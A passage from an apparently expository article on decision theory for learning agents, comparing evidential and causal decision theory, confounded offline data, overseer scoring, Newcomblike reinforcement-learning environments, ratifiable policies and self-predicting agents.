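In this graph the craving is the action's only parent, apart from private randomness. The tickle defence therefore relies on the same condition as Schulte and Poupart's lemma, that the model's input includes every parent of the action. Eells's agent has to know its own motives, while a model trained on another agent's log needs a record of that agent's motives. When an agent learns from its own experience, these are the same motives. Schulte and Poupart claim that a program has access to the causes of its own outputs, which is in effect the tickle defence applied to software.

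David Lewis accepted that no conflict arises for a fully rational agent with this kind of self-knowledge. He objected that decision theory should also guide agents who are only partly rational, because something besides belief and desire influences their choices or because they can't tell how strong their desires are. The gambler who doesn't notice that he is drunk is an example. Huttegger replies that CDT also requires more than real people can manage, such as weighing every relevant causal relationship, and that the theories should be compared at their best. That seems a fair way to compare ideals, but it doesn't help an engineer whose log omits the demonstrators' motives, so Lewis's objection still applies to offline data.

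EDT also requires positivity. If the known motives fully determine the action, every other action has probability zero and its EDT value is undefined. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) notes this problem and a related one with actions that are merely improbable. If an agent would take the best action only after being corrupted by cosmic rays, EDT may reject that action, because an agent that takes it has probably been corrupted and would pay a lot to be reset. Everitt and colleagues avoid undefined values by requiring the agent's model to leave some uncertainty about every action. The −9 in the table above similarly depends on some people with the craving refusing the kitten.

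*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) questions whether the statistics apply to the agent in the smoking version. It assumes that the lesion affects neither which decision theory an agent follows nor the agent's model of the world. Under this assumption, the lesion would have no effect on who smokes if everyone followed EDT or CDT. Any correlation between the lesion and smoking must therefore come from people who follow neither theory, so an agent that follows one has reason to doubt that its own choice is evidence about the lesion.

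### Deliberation that removes the correlation

Huttegger thinks the weakest part of Eells's argument is its account of how an agent comes to know its final motives. He models deliberation as a process in which the agent's probability of choosing each action changes as it thinks. He works with Newcomb's problem, but the toxoplasmosis problem has the same structure, because in both of them one action is better by a fixed amount whatever the hidden fact is. Let d be the agent's current value of p(parasite|pet) − p(parasite|don't pet). Under EDT, petting the kitten is then better than not petting it by

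1 − 10d.

At the start d is 0.6, so petting is worse by 5. It becomes the better action once d falls below 0.1.

In an earlier model by Brian Skyrms, the agent's probability of petting the kitten, q, falls as long as petting has the lower value, and the correlation d shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain of either action. If d = 2.4q(1 − q) and the agent starts at q = 0.5, q falls to 0.044. There d is 0.1, the two actions have equal value, and deliberation stops. If q fell any further, petting would become the better action and q would rise again, so the agent remains almost sure, but never certain, that it will refuse. Only an agent that starts with q above 0.956 ends up certain to pet the kitten, whereas CDT recommends petting from any starting point.

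Huttegger keeps the first assumption and replaces the second. In his model, d keeps shrinking for as long as the agent reflects on its motives, even if the agent is still undecided. The agent may lean towards refusing at first, but d keeps falling after the two values become equal, so petting becomes the better action and q rises to 1. He argues that a tie between the actions is no reason to stop thinking, because the agent may have more to learn about its motives while the action is still evidence about the hidden fact.

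The shrinking of d is an assumption of the model, and most of the argument depends on it. Huttegger accepts that the assumption can fail, for example when the agent believes that someone else knows more than it does about how it makes decisions. He restricts the reconciliation to agents that act with "integrity", meaning that only their beliefs, their utilities and a decision rule they endorse determine what they do. The correlation does not have to vanish. In the example it has to fall below 0.1, but a hidden influence could keep it above that.

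A planner with a fixed transition model doesn't update p(s'|s,a) as it plans. Searching for longer can change which action it chooses, but won't correct a confounded model. Huttegger notes that if the conditional probabilities stay fixed, deliberation almost always ends in the evidential choice.

### Sequences of decisions

For sequences of decisions, Everitt and colleagues find one natural version of CDT and two of EDT. All three give an action the expected utility of the next observation plus the value of continuing with the planned policy π. They differ in the probability they use for the next observation o, given the history h and the next action a:

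- action-evidential: p(o|h,a)
- policy-evidential: p(o|h,a, and later actions follow π)
- causal: p(o|h,do(a))

The policy-evidential version treats the agent's whole plan as evidence, including what it would do in situations that may never arise. CDT has no such second version, because an intervention on a later action is not evidence about an earlier observation and adding the later interventions therefore changes nothing.

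To separate the three, Everitt and colleagues let the agent first decide whether to pay a doctor 4 to remove any parasite. An agent that doesn't pay always meets a kitten if it is healthy, and meets one with probability 0.2 if it is infected. The other numbers are as before, and the values in the last row follow from the same numbers.

| Version | Estimated risk of illness without the doctor | Value without the doctor | Value with the doctor | Choice |
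|---|---|---|---|---|
| action-evidential | 0.43 | −4.3 | −4 | see the doctor |
| policy-evidential | 0.35 | −3.5 | −4 | don't |
| causal | 0.50 | −4.4 | −4 | see the doctor |

The policy-evidential agent plans to refuse any kitten it meets. Because people who refuse kittens are less often infected, it takes this plan as evidence that it is healthy enough to skip the doctor. The action-evidential agent counts a refusal as evidence only once it has met a kitten, so its estimated chance of infection falls less.

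The two kinds of EDT correspond to two kinds of model from the FuzzyBear problem. Suppose the plan is to visit the forest and hug whatever is there, with the same data as before. The action-evidential formula uses the bear's ordinary probabilities after the visit, so the plan is worth 0.25, as in a one-step observation model. The policy-evidential formula treats the planned hug as evidence that the bear is a teddy, so the plan is worth 0.85, as in the partial model. A policy-evidential agent would still reject the plan, because Everitt and colleagues allow only plans that the agent would carry out at every later step, and an agent that saw a grizzly would run. A planner cannot make this check with a partial model that does not represent the bear.

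All three versions, including the causal one, treat past actions as evidence. Suppose a causal agent has petted a kitten, and a doctor then offers it a cure at a price of 6. The agent assigns probability 0.8 to being infected, expects to lose 8 without the cure, and buys it. An agent using the interventional formula of Ortega and colleagues, which drops the factor for every past action, would keep the probability at 0.5, expect to lose 5, and decline. Buying the cure is right if the parasite influenced the choice to pet the kitten. But if the agent petted the kitten only because it calculated that CDT recommends petting it, the update is the same self-delusion as in the prize-or-frog problem, and applying CDT to the next action does not prevent it.

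CDT's recommendations also depend on what the modeller counts as a hidden fact. Everitt and colleagues show that averaging over the hidden state in any model, and attributing the remaining uncertainty to chance, leaves the probabilities of everything observable unchanged. Both kinds of EDT therefore recommend the same actions as before. CDT now gives the same recommendations as the action-evidential version, because there is no hidden state left for the action to be evidence about. A transition model trained on logs without u is already such a model, so a planner that applied CDT to the pooled driving model as if it were the complete causal model would still keep speed.

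### The data each theory needs

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) expresses decision theories as different queries to the same graph. In a mechanised graph, each ordinary variable has an extra parent, its mechanism, which sets the variable's distribution given its other parents. The mechanism of a decision D is the agent's decision rule, written D̃. D has a probability distribution, unlike a decision in an influence diagram.

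In a graph of the toxoplasmosis problem, one arrow would run from the parasite to the decision rule and another from the rule to the decision. EDT conditions on the decision, which is evidence about the rule and so about the parasite. CDT sets the decision from outside, which cuts the arrow from the rule, so the decision is no longer evidence about the parasite. The two theories agree if the agent can observe a variable that blocks the back-door path. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a Newcomb problem with transparent boxes, where an agent that can see what the predictor put in the box gets no further evidence about the contents from its own choice.

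The graph can also represent a policy intervention, written do(D̃). An agent following a third theory, functional decision theory, chooses by policy intervention but assumes that every copy of its decision rule would change too. MacDermott and colleagues ask how to find the expected utilities that each theory requires.

| Theory | What it computes | Where the numbers could come from |
|---|---|---|
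| EDT | E[U \| D=d, observations] | watching similar agents face the same problem, and recording their observations, actions and utilities |
| CDT | E[U \| do(D=d), observations] | assigning actions to similar agents at random, from outside the system |
| CDT applied to whole rules | E[U \| do(D̃)] | assigning decision rules to similar agents at random |
| Functional decision theory | E[U \| do(D̃)], with all copies changing together | no known procedure |

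If a coin decides who pets the kitten, about half of each group will be infected, and the average utilities will be close to CDT's −4 and −5. The coin has to be outside the system because, if a predictor foresaw the result and responded to it, the trial would measure the effect of the action together with the predictor's response.

MacDermott and colleagues consider the probabilities EDT needs easier to obtain, because observation is enough. The driving log does not provide them, however. The recorded agents would have to face the same problem as the planner, and the log would have to include what they observed, but the drivers saw tail lights that the planner does not see. Someone who followed EDT and knew this would not treat the planner's braking as a sign that the car ahead is braking, since nothing connects the two. The planner's mistake therefore comes from using the drivers' conditional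 probabilities in EDT's formula instead of the planner's own, which EDT does not require. The two theories disagree only when the agent's own choice is evidence about a hidden fact that the choice does not affect, as it would be if the parasite influenced the agent.

### When an overseer scores the actions

An agent's decision formula doesn't always determine which decision theory its behaviour fits. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) models reinforcement learning as an agent that maximises a score from an overseer. After each action, the overseer estimates how much utility resulted. The overseer can condition on the action, as in EDT, or treat it as an intervention, as in CDT, and the agent can use either theory to predict its score.

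Whether the agent's or the overseer's decision theory determines the choice depends on what the overseer observes. If the overseer eventually sees whether the agent petted the kitten and whether the agent is ill, it knows the utility, and its own theory makes no difference. An EDT agent then expects a score of −7 for petting and −2 for refusing, so it refuses. A CDT agent expects −4 and −5, so it pets the kitten. If the overseer sees only the action, it has to estimate the probability of illness itself. An EDT overseer gives −7 for petting and −2 for refusing, so either kind of agent refuses. A CDT overseer gives −4 and −5, so either kind of agent pets the kitten.

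| What the overseer sees | Overseer's theory | EDT agent | CDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| the action and the illness | either | refuses | pets |
| only the action | EDT | refuses | refuses |
| only the action | CDT | pets | pets |

Oesterheld proves the general result for single decisions by agents that already have a model of the world. He points out that it forces a causal overseer to choose between an accurate estimate and what it considers the right incentive. Once somebody has petted a kitten, even a defender of CDT agrees that −7 is the best estimate of how things went for them, but an agent given that score learns to refuse to pet kittens.

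Designers who want the agent to act on the overseer's decision theory should have the overseer score each action before observing the results, though this makes the scores less accurate and may slow learning. If the overseer bases its scores on both the action and its observations of the world, Oesterheld recommends ensuring that the overseer and agent follow the same theory.

A reward model trained on logged outcomes can act as an overseer that sees only the action. If the driving log omits the tail lights, the model will rate braking as riskier than keeping speed and give it a lower reward. A planner that maximises this reward will keep speed even if its transition model is causally correct.

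## Environments that respond to the agent's policy

So far, we have assumed that the environment responds only to the agent's actions. But a driver who has studied how a planner behaves can react to its policy before the planner brakes or keeps its speed. Changing the policy then also changes the environment, which breaks the modularity assumption.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, give an example with autonomous vehicles. To test a careful driving style, an operator could have each car choose between careful and aggressive driving at random every morning. Other drivers don't know which style a car is using that day, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving may well perform better. But if the operator then has every car drive carefully, other drivers learn that these cars give way, and cut in front of them more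 often.

The trial can mislead the operator, as in this invented example. Let q be the share of days on which the cars drive carefully, and suppose other drivers know q. An average trip takes 30 + 20q minutes on a careful day and 40 + 5q on an aggressive one, counting accident risk as lost time. In the trial q is 0.5, so trips average 40 minutes on careful days and 42.5 on aggressive ones. But if the cars then drive carefully every day, trips average 50 minutes, compared with 40 if they always drive aggressively. The trial correctly measured the effect of each style at q = 0.5, but the operator needed to know the effect of changing q.

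### Newcomb's problem with two predictors

Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb, is the standard example of an environment that responds to a policy. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box ("one-boxing"), and nothing if the predictor expected it to take both ("two-boxing"). The agent chooses after the predictor has acted, so two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains, but agents who one-box usually leave with far more money.

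Suppose an agent plays many rounds and one-boxes with probability q, using a random number to make each choice. It estimates the value of each choice by its average winnings. The result depends on what the predictor can foresee:

- Predictor A reads q in the agent's code and fills the box with probability q, without knowing the random number.
- Predictor B foresees the choice itself, random number included, with 99% accuracy.

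With Predictor A, the box is full with probability q whichever choice the agent makes. The learned values are $1,000,000q for one-boxing and $1,000,000q + $1,000 for two-boxing, so the value of two-boxing is $1,000 higher for any q. With Predictor B, one-boxing earns 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average, and two-boxing earns 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000.

Overriding the agent's choice with a coin flip that the predictor cannot observe measures the effect of the choice alone. Predictor A still fills the box with probability q, so the values stay the same. Predictor B still forecasts what the agent would have chosen and fills the box with probability 0.99q + 0.01(1 − q), so two-boxing is better by $1,000 with Predictor B as well. The table gives average winnings per round, with q = 0.5 in the first four rows.

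| Quantity | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|
| Learned value of one-boxing | $500,000 | $990,000 |
| Learned value of two-boxing | $501,000 | $11,000 |
| One-boxing when the hidden coin decides | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Two-boxing when the hidden coin decides | $501,000 | $501,000 |
| Policy of always one-boxing | $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| Policy of always two-boxing | $1,000 | $11,000 |

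With Predictor A, the agent learns the true effects of its actions, but these are a poor basis for choosing a policy. Two-boxing is the better action at every q, yet the agent's average winnings, $1,000 + $999,000q, rise with q. With Predictor B, the learned values are confounded because the random number influences both the choice and the contents of the box. The learned value of each choice happens to equal what the agent would earn by always making that choice.

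### Recording the random number

Schulte and Poupart's lemma allows an action to have its own source of randomness as long as nothing else depends on that source. Predictor B violates that condition. Recording the seed the program uses to compute its random number would block the back-door path. But q and the seed together determine the choice, so the log contains only one choice for each seed.

| Choice that the seed produces | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
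|---|---|---|
| one-box | $990,000 | $991,000 (never in the log) |
| two-box | $10,000 (never in the log) | $11,000 |

Recording the seed thus removes the confounding but violates positivity. A model trained on this log must extrapolate to the two missing values, and the data would not correct a model that ignored the seed and predicted $990,000 for all one-boxing. The agent could fill the gaps with a second source of randomness that the predictor cannot observe, such as hardware noise that occasionally reverses the agent's choice. This would be a small version of the hidden-coin trial.

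### Ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues write the next state as T(s,a,π) and the reward as R(s,a,s',π), where π is the agent's policy. A Markov decision process is the special case in which neither depends on π. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability of each action but not which action the agent will take. According to them, an ordinary decision process can represent a predictor that foresees actions with a fixed accuracy. They consider the predictor that knows only the probabilities more realistic for AI, because anyone with a program's source code can work out its probabilities, but the program can generate numbers that are hard to foresee.

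"Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments" studies agents that learn a value for each action in each state and increasingly choose the action with the highest value. A policy is strongly ratifiable if every action it sometimes takes has the highest expected reward when the environment is responding to that policy. With Predictor A, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to always two-box. If an agent always one-boxed, the opaque box would be full, so taking both boxes would give it $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000.

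The main theorem assumes that the agent's choices become greedy and that its values become accurate for any policy it converges to. If its policy converges, the limit must be strongly ratifiable in every state that the agent keeps visiting. Otherwise some other action would be worth more under that policy, and the agent would eventually learn this and change its policy. Q-learning and similar methods meet the accuracy condition if the agent tries every action infinitely often with suitable learning rates, and if the environment responds continuously to the policy. In the driving example, the ratifiable policy is to drive carefully on two-thirds of days, when both styles take 43.3 minutes. The best policy is to drive carefully on one-sixth of days, which averages 39.6 minutes, but an agent of this type cannot converge to it.

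An agent that stops exploring only has to meet a weaker condition, that all the actions its policy takes are equally good. Every deterministic policy meets this condition, including always one-boxing. An agent could therefore settle on one-boxing because it no longer tries two-boxing, which would pay $1,000 more.

Bell and colleagues prove that a strongly ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds continuously, but the agent may be unable to reach it. In their version of Death in Damascus, the agent chooses between two cities. Death reads the agent's policy and picks a city with the same probabilities, and the agent gets a reward of 10 if it avoids Death. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An agent that takes its highest-valued action except for occasional exploration never chooses the two cities with equal probability, so it cannot converge.

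A softmax agent, which gives better actions higher probabilities, can learn to choose randomly between actions. The researchers tested softmax agents on a variant in which the ratifiable policy chooses one city two-thirds of the time. The agents reliably learned this policy if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. But the researchers also constructed a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy gives each action equal probability, and learning pushes the agent away from that policy whenever it gets close. They proved that, with probability 1, the agent's policy never converges in this problem.

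Even how often the agent takes each action may not converge. In one experiment, agents played rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that chose its actions with the same probabilities as they did, and a loss subtracted ten times as much reward as a win added. In five simulated runs, the agents moved through the actions in longer and longer cycles. Bell and colleagues believe that the action frequencies never converge, but have not proved it.

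### When reinforcement learners one-box

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher on the theory of learning agents, has argued that any reinforcement learner will learn to one-box in the repeated Newcomb problem because one-boxing earns more. The learner treats its actions as causes of whatever follows them, so it learns a model in which taking one box makes the money appear. She concludes that the causation in a learned model need not be physical.

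This is right for Predictor B, where the learned values are $990,000 and $11,000. It doesn't conflict with the theorem on ratifiable policies, which for Newcomb's problem concerns Predictor A. Kosoy says that a predictor that responds to the agent's probabilities is harder to learn about from experience. She also says that an agent will converge to two-boxing if the predictor analyses the agent's code and ignores the agent's choices.

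Her argument also covers a predictor that learns from past choices. Suppose it fills the box whenever the agent one-boxed in the previous round. One-boxing then costs $1,000 now and brings $1,000,000 in the next round, so it pays unless the agent values a dollar in the next round at less than a tenth of a cent. The choice causes the later payoff in the ordinary way, and a transition model that includes the previous choice in the state will represent this correctly.

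An agent can also learn to favour one-boxing against Predictor A if its own policy has changed over time. Suppose its log contains equal numbers of rounds with q = 0.9 and q = 0.1. Nine-tenths of the one-boxing comes from the rounds with q = 0.9, so the box was full in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of one-boxing rounds, but in only 18% of two-boxing rounds. The learned values are $820,000 for one-boxing and $181,000 for two-boxing. The confounder is q, which influences both the choice and the box. If the model receives q as an input, two-boxing is again better by $1,000.

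Old data can even keep an agent one-boxing most of the time. Suppose an agent averages its winnings over all past rounds and one-boxes except when it occasionally explores. Ignoring the slight effect of exploration on the predictor, exploratory two-boxing earns $1,001,000, so its average eventually exceeds that of one-boxing and the agent switches. The predictor then leaves the box empty, and a single payment of $1,000 lowers the average for two-boxing enough that the agent returns to one-boxing. It takes about 1,000 more successful explorations before the agent switches again. The agent's policy never converges, so the main theorem does not apply, but the agent one-boxes in almost every round.

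### Agents that predict their own actions

An agent that is unsure of its own policy can treat each of its actions as evidence about that policy, and so about any predictor that has read the policy. Some theorists deliberately design agents that do this. They usually start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised reinforcement learner, which considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. AIXI treats itself as outside the environment, so only its percepts (observations and rewards) change these weights.

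Wyeth and Hutter study a variant, joint AIXI, whose hypotheses predict actions and percepts together. If hypothesis i has prior weight w_i and gives probability ν_i(h,a) to the history h followed by action a, its weight becomes proportional to w_i × ν_i(h,a). Taking an action therefore shifts weight toward hypotheses that gave it a higher probability, as in the action-evidential version of decision theory. Suppose such an agent thinks its own q is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. Facing Predictor A for the first time, it would value one-boxing at $820,000 and two-boxing at $181,000, the same values the model trained on the mixed log gave. If it later became certain of q, two-boxing would be better by $1,000.

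Wyeth and Hutter's proofs concern what such an agent can learn, and do not cover Newcomb's problem. Joint AIXI's model can fail to learn an environment that repeats the agent's last action, because joint AIXI's own behaviour is too complex to be among its hypotheses. In the same environment, ordinary AIXI's model always gives the true percepts a probability above a fixed positive number. Wyeth and Hutter also describe a third model, which reweights joint hypotheses only by how well they predict percepts. Up to a constant factor, it gives the true percepts at least as much probability as either of the other two.

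Meulemans and colleagues prove a positive result by assuming that this difficulty does not arise, and then construct an idealised predictor that satisfies the assumption. They call an agent and its environment together a universe. If the agent's prior gives some weight to the true universe, including the agent itself, its predictions almost surely converge to the true probabilities. Planning also requires the model to give every possible history a probability above zero, a form of positivity they call a "grain of uncertainty".

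The convergence covers only the actions that the agent takes. An agent that always one-boxes against Predictor A might keep believing that the box would be empty if it took both. The belief would be false, since a single unexpected choice does not change q, but the agent would earn $1,000,000 a round by acting on it. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in repeated games their agents approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is best given its own beliefs, though those beliefs may be wrong about what would follow other actions. Bell and colleagues reach a different conclusion for Predictor A because their agents keep exploring.

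Meulemans and colleagues show that a fully planning agent that predicts its own actions behaves exactly like a conventional one if its prior treats its policy and the environment as independent. Its behaviour changes if it starts out believing that the two are related, for instance because another agent runs similar code. They argue that such beliefs follow from preferring simple hypotheses, since a universe with two similar agents takes less information to describe than one with two different agents.

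The main example is a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and its copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If the agent expects the copy to match its choice with probability m, cooperating is worth 2m and defecting is worth m + 3(1 − m), so it cooperates when m is above 0.75. This reasoning is sound only if the agent's choices really are related to the copy's. Otherwise, the agent is deluding itself in the same way as in the prize-or-frog problem.

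### Intervening on the policy

In MacDermott and colleagues' mechanised graph of Newcomb's problem, the agent's decision rule influences both the action and the prediction. Setting the rule therefore changes both, while setting only the action leaves the prediction unchanged. If an experimenter assigned rules to agents at random and let Predictor A read them, the agents assigned to one-box would earn $1,000,000 and those assigned to two-box would earn $1,000.

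A log may contain many different actions but only one policy, in which case positivity fails for policies. Positivity is also much harder to achieve for policies than for actions. With two actions and ten states, there are 1,024 deterministic policies, so a model must generalise from a few of them to the rest.

A transition model has no input for the policy, so it cannot represent what Predictor A does when the policy changes. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a related argument in comments on IAFF-User-111 (2015), *Some work on connecting UDT and Reinforcement Learning*. He argued that if the policy affects the world only through the agent's actions, conditioning on the policy is the same as intervening on it, and evidential and causal decision theory agree. IAFF-User-111 replied that the proposed model gave the probability of a whole trajectory for each policy, so it could contain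 correlations that do not run through the actions. Christiano accepted this. Bell and colleagues mention that models that predict expected reward directly from the policy might avoid the failures their paper describes, but they are unsure how practical such models are.

Choosing a policy also requires deciding which observations to take into account. MacDermott and colleagues discuss a version of the problem in which both boxes are transparent and the predictor forecasts, with 99% accuracy, what the agent would do on seeing the million. Once the agent sees it, both evidential and causal decision theory recommend taking both boxes. Agents that reason this way seldom see a full box, and average $11,000. An agent that had committed to one-boxing on seeing the million would average $990,010. To choose that policy without a prior commitment, an agent has to compare whole policies while ignoring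 what it has already seen.

In a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of the agent, the best rule depends on whether intervening on the agent's rule also changes the copy's. If the copy's rule stays the same, the best rule is still to defect. Functional decision theory assumes that both rules change together, so it recommends cooperating.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that compares policies. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of decision-making for agents whose hypotheses cannot capture the whole world. When the agent has no basis for assigning probabilities to several possibilities, it keeps them all and chooses the policy with the best worst case.

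In their version of Newcomb's problem, the boxes hold 1 and 10. The predictor reads the agent's probability p of one-boxing and has accuracy α, so it predicts one-boxing with probability (2α − 1)p + (1 − α). The expected reward is

10 × [(2α − 1)p + (1 − α)] + (1 − p),

which rises with p if α is above 0.55. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent one-boxed above that accuracy and two-boxed below it, as it should.

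The researchers gave the agent the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the way the prediction depends on p, so it did not have to learn them. It then picked the best of a set of candidate policies. Since it knew the environment exactly, the worst-case rule seems to have played no part, and any planner that maximised this formula over p would do the same. The experiment confirms that evaluating policies gives the right answer when the model includes their effect on the environment, but it does not show how an agent could learn that effect from data.

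The same researchers tested learning in a different problem, with two slot-machine arms whose payouts did not depend on the agent's policy. In some worlds, the arm that paid out more often also carried a small risk of losing 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky but a conventional Bayesian agent started out believing that 1% were, its median shortfall from the best possible policy was 610. The infra-Bayesian agent's caution kept its shortfall to 9.6. In mostly safe worlds, where the Bayesian agent's prior was correct, the same caution left the infra-Bayesian agent with a shortfall of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for the Bayesian agent.
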